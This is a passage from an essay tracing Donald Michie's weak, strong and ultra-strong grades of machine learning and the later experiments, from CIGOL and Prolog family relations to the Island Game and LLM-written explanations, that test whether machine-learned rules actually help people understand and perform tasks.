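B. P. Bloomfield, a critic of rule induction, asked why experts who cannot explain their decisions should be any better at choosing examples. Bratko and Michie replied that experience had shown they were, and cited the soybean study. They also had to answer his complaint about attributes. Bloomfield had used Expert-Ease, a commercial induction package, to find a rule for recognising points on a diagonal line through the origin of a graph. Given the coordinates *x* and *y*, it produced a weak, makeshift rule. With one more attribute, whether *x* equals *y*, the rule needs only one question.

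Bratko and Michie accepted the point but replied that a rule written by hand is equally limited by the terms available to its author. That is true of a finished rule, but a person writing one can notice that *x* and *y* are always equal and add the missing term, whereas ID3 can only choose from the attributes it is given. Bratko and Michie reported that induction helps experts see where an attribute is missing, but the expert still has to think of it. They disclosed that Michie was a director of the company that sold Expert-Ease.

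By 1988 Stephen Muggleton, a member of Michie's group, had written CIGOL, a program that could propose new terms. In one session, a user entered a chess position that was illegal because the white king on c4 stood diagonally next to the black king on d5. The user then entered a similar position with the kings on c5 and d6. CIGOL first suggested that every position with the kings on those two files and the white rook on its current square was illegal, but the user rejected this. It then proposed a relation that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, which the user, when prompted for a name, called "adjacent".

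The user played a small but necessary part in this exchange. Recognising and naming the relation made the rule readable, and rejecting the first suggestion kept it correct. When Muggleton's colleagues ran a version that accepted every proposal automatically, false generalisations usually got into the rules.

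## Tests on people and the position in 2026

CIGOL's user could follow what the program proposed, but nobody checked whether the user then recognised illegal positions any better. In 1988 Michie set a standard that depends on this kind of check. In a conference paper, *Machine Learning in the Next Five Years*, he sorted learning programs into three grades:

- **Weak:** the program predicts better as it gets more data.
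- **Strong:** the program also states what it has learned in symbolic form, for example as rules.
- **Ultra-strong:** the program also teaches what it has learned to people, who then do better at the task than people who have studied only the training data.

Quinlan's unreadable chess tree shows why Michie needed the third grade, ultra-strong learning. The tree was symbolic, so it passed as strong learning on this wording. It fails the stricter version in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023), which requires a strong learner to communicate in a form that people can comprehend. The ultra-strong grade avoids an argument over what counts as comprehensible, because researchers can test people and compare their scores.

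Nobody seems to have run such a test for almost thirty years. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt. They thought researchers had concentrated on accuracy because it was easy to measure, while there was no agreed measure of comprehension.

### Measuring an explanation

Muggleton and colleagues took their idea from school reading tests, in which a child reads a passage and answers questions about it. In their definition, people study a rule briefly, put it away and classify new cases. Their average accuracy is the rule's comprehensibility. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, turned this into a measure of what an explanation adds:

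explanatory effect = mean score with the machine's explanation − mean score with examples only

An explanation is beneficial if the effect is positive and harmful if it is negative. Suppose 60 trainee engineers are learning which pumps to stop. All of them study the same set of pumps that have already been classified, but 20 also get a tree with two questions and another 20 get a tree with forty. They then put their notes away and judge 20 new pumps. The scores below are invented.

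| Study material | Mean correct out of 20 | Score | Explanatory effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 13 | 65% | – |
| Examples and two-question tree | 17 | 85% | +20 points |
| Examples and forty-question tree | 11 | 55% | −10 points |

The forty-question tree does harm, even if it is perfectly accurate, because the trainees spend their time on something they cannot remember, while those with only the examples work out a rough rule of their own. Groups of 20 can also differ by luck, so researchers need a statistical test before they call an effect real. If the trainees could already judge nearly every pump, even an excellent explanation would have almost no effect.

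Under this definition, people study the explanation but cannot see it during the test, so a low score may only mean that they forgot a rule they had understood. This makes the measure more useful to a teacher than to a designer of Michie's control rooms, where a supervisor would have the explanation on the screen.

### Family relations

Muggleton and colleagues started with definitions of grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor, written in the programming language Prolog with the letter *p* in place of each name. Cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück answered seven questions about each definition and tried to say what *p* meant. The team analysed results from 78 of the 87 students who took part.

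The length of a definition was a poor guide to its difficulty. Great-grandparent takes eight rules if the program has no separate term for "parent", yet the students scored highest on it, averaging about 6.2 out of 7. They scored lowest on ancestor, averaging about 4.2, although its definition is short. That definition refers to itself (an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor), so the reader has to apply it repeatedly. All the students met the problems in the same order. Practice may have helped them with great-grandparent, which came third, but they did worst on ancestor even though it came last.

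Students who could name a relation also understood it better. The 32 who recognised "ancestor" averaged 5.8, against 3.1 for the 39 who gave a wrong name. This may be simply because able students do well at both naming and understanding. Adding a term for "parent" cuts the definition of "great-grandparent" from eight rules to three, but the evidence that this helped was marginal and came from only one version of the test. It is therefore weak evidence for the idea behind Shapiro's split trees, that people follow a rule more easily when it is divided into parts.

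To test ultra-strong learning, Michie's third grade, the team disguised the grandparent relation as a problem in an invented chemistry. Participants could not find the rule from examples, but they applied it correctly once they saw the version that a program called Metagol had learned. This was the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. The disguise made an explanation more likely to help, since people who can learn almost nothing from the examples have the most to gain from seeing the rule.

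### Help and harm in the Island Game

Ai and colleagues next tested three groups on noughts and crosses and found no consistent effect. They attributed this to the adults already knowing the game and the schoolchildren having too much to take in. They then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which a player wins by taking all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. These winning sets correspond to the lines on a noughts-and-crosses board.

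The team recruited 90 people online and analysed 58 with middling initial scores, 29 in each of two groups. Everyone chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more and took a second test using the original 15 positions, rotated and flipped. During training, one group learned only which moves were right. The other also saw text and pictures, based on a program's rules, that explained why one move won and the alternative did not.

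| Positions that the player can win in | What the rule tells the player to do | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One move | Make the move that wins | None found |
| Two moves | Make two pairs and leave the opponent none | Beneficial |
| Three moves | Make one pair, then reach a position that wins in two whatever the reply | Harmful |

A pair is two marks in a line with the third place free. A player with two pairs threatens to win in two places, and the opponent can block only one.

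To explain these results, Ai and colleagues proposed a cognitive window with two bounds. One limits the number of rules people can learn. The program makes each rule by choosing one of *m* templates and filling its slots from *p* available terms. A template with *j* conditions has *j* + 1 slots, one for each condition and one for the conclusion. The number of possible sets of *n* rules is therefore (*m* × *p*ʲ⁺¹)ⁿ. In the Island Game *m* is 4, *p* is 2 and *j* is 2, so there are 32 possible rules. That gives 1,024 possible sets of two rules, about a million sets of four, and about 34 billion sets of seven, the number of rules in the strategy for winning in three moves. Based on what participants wrote about their strategies, the team put the limit at two rules for the online group and four for a small group of students.

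The other bound is on the effort of using a rule, measured by how many symbols a person has to keep in mind. A noughts-and-crosses position takes ten symbols, one for each square and one for the board, and working out a single legal move takes 34. A rule can help only if using it takes less effort than solving the problem from basic knowledge. The rule for winning in one move fails this test, because anybody who knows how to play would look for the winning move anyway.

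*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* connects these bounds with Michie's human window, though the two differ slightly. Michie asked how much calculation a person could manage at all. Under the cognitive window, a rule that is easy to apply can still be useless if the problem is just as easy to solve without it.

The evidence for the exact position of the window is weak. The team set the window's limits, two and four rules, using answers from the same experiment, and only one of the three strategies, winning in three moves, exceeded them. The finding of harm matters more because it shows that a correct, readable explanation can leave people worse off.

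People who scored higher could not always explain their strategy. In a subsample, people who had seen explanations gave 37 accounts of the two-move strategy, of which only 2 were good by the team's standard. The others gave 33, of which 1 was good. Michie's experts also had trouble putting their skill into words. A supervisor who has to justify overruling a machine may need the ability to explain as well as a good score.

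### Teaching in order, and with language models

Michie had noticed that experts train apprentices on a graded series of examples. In 2022 some of the same researchers tested whether the order of lessons matters (*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*). Participants used a balance to put fruit in order of weight. Half learned to merge two sorted rows before learning to sort a jumbled row, and the other half learned sorting first. Within each half, some people saw explanations of merging based on a program's rules. The team recruited 124 people and analysed the results of 79, in four groups of about 20.

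People who learned merging first scored higher at sorting. The explanations made no significant difference to scores on either task. All the groups took the sorting test last, so those who learned sorting second had practised it more recently, and the team acknowledged that this might have affected the scores.

The explanations may have changed how people sorted. Of the 20 people who learned merging first and saw explanations, 7 used something like quicksort in training and 13 did in the test. Quicksort is an efficient method that splits a row around one item. But the team reported whichever method had gained most in each group, and some gains will appear by chance when results are selected this way.

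Researchers had written the explanations in these trials from handmade templates, which take expert work for every new subject. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), Ai, Langer and colleagues asked whether language models could write the explanations instead. Participants had to choose the best first test for finding one faulty part in an electrical circuit. If any of eight parts could be at fault, a test that splits them into two groups of four removes one bit of uncertainty, while a test that separates one part from the other seven removes only 0.54 bits.

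A program learned a strategy for choosing tests, two language models described its code in English, and a third turned the descriptions into an explanation. Three models then graded the explanations, and two of the three had also written some of them. Human experts made the final choice and had to reject some high-scoring explanations that ignored the structure of the circuit.

The team recruited 150 people and analysed 144. Forty had no explanation, 62 had one written by the language models and 42 had a short one by an expert. The explanations made no significant difference in circuits or in two related tasks, tracing a blocked water pipe and finding a number in an ordered list. Among the 56 people who had started well, the expert's explanation helped with circuits and the models' did not, although the model judges had rated the longer, machine-written kind higher. This subgroup analysis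 was exploratory, so the result needs to be tested in a new trial.

The models in that trial date from 2024 and early 2025, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable. A new trial might well turn out differently, but its designers would still have to test people, because the judges' marks in that trial did not predict what people learned.

Muggleton and Schmid co-wrote all four studies, so no one has yet confirmed the results independently. The participants were learners, and none of them had to watch a machine at work and decide whether to overrule it, which was the job that worried Michie.

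### Lessons for grandmasters

Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2026, with a preface from 2020) puts AlphaGo in Michie's weak grade. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, doesn't state what it has learned as rules, but Go players study its games for ideas. Researchers have since tried to extract such ideas from AlphaZero, a related program that learned chess without human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from the activity inside its neural network.

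*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for concepts that human games lack. The team chose positions that illustrated each concept and gave them to four of the world's top grandmasters. All four did better afterwards.

Michie and Hayes-Michie had much less success in 1988, when they sent strong players a single perfect win and asked for its main ideas. A set of positions chosen to show one idea seems to be better teaching material. But only four grandmasters were tested, and their improvement was measured against their own earlier scores, while Michie's third grade requires a comparison with people who have studied only the training data. The grandmasters also learned from examples rather than stated rules, so if the gain is real, people can learn things from a machine that nobody has yet put into words.

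### What later authors cite

This research rarely cites the book itself. The 2022 study of sequential teaching lists papers by Michie from 1982, 1988 and 1991 but not *The Creative Computer*, and Ai and colleagues cite only the 1988 paper in their 2025 trial. Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera, however, quote the book at length.

Other work has also drawn on the three grades. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) uses the ultra-strong grade to argue that something counts as an explanation only if it works for its user. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) cites the tests based on that grade to dispute the claim that interpretability has no mathematical definition. According to *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, the grades influenced a three-way classification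 of AI tools for scientific discovery.

Part of this influence came through personal contact, since Muggleton had belonged to Michie's group. The AlphaZero studies have a similar aim, but that is not evidence that research on what happens inside neural networks grew out of Michie's work.

### Proofs that nobody has to understand

By 2026 machines were producing knowledge faster than people could absorb it. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee of a leading conference in theoretical computer science wrote that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee now requires a video of an author explaining each submission. This is a looser check than Michie's test on new problems, which is harder to fake than an explanation an author can rehearse.

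The strongest objection to Michie also comes from mathematics. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. If the kernel accepts a proof, people can trust the theorem without understanding the proof, even if it has a million lines that nobody has read. A demand for readable proofs could then only slow mathematicians down.

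This objection holds for the proof, but people still have to understand the statement being proved. Suppose engineers want to prove that their control software will never let the pressure in a boiler exceed 10 bar. They write the statement in terms of the gauge reading, and Lean accepts the proof. If the gauge then sticks at 8, the boiler can burst even though the theorem is true. The statement therefore has to lie inside the human window, even if the proof is far outside it. This requires much less than Michie demanded, and it may be enough for some control software.

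A checked proof also does not supply the ideas behind a result. Even with a certificate that Thompson's chess table was correct, Berliner and Day would not have known how it defended so well.

Outside mathematics, this kind of checking has limited use, because no proof can establish that a storm will arrive tomorrow or that a soybean plant has a particular disease. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) likewise distinguishes mathematics, which relies on proof, from empirical science, which relies on experiment. He expects machines to form hypotheses, run experiments in robotic laboratories and revise their beliefs, and he makes ultra-strong learning a central objective for them. He also expects them to study systems too complicated for unaided human science, where some answers may be impossible to explain in a way people can follow.

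Experiments can partly replace understanding. A clinical trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows why. But a trial takes time and covers only the kinds of patient who took part. King warns that AI scientists could automate error and connect their reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions, so he wants a complete record of where each result came from.

In Michie's hardest cases, people can rely on neither a proof nor a series of trials. During the 1979 false alarm at NORAD, the officers could not repeat the event to see how often such reports were true, and a proof that the software handled its input correctly would not have shown that the input was simulation data.
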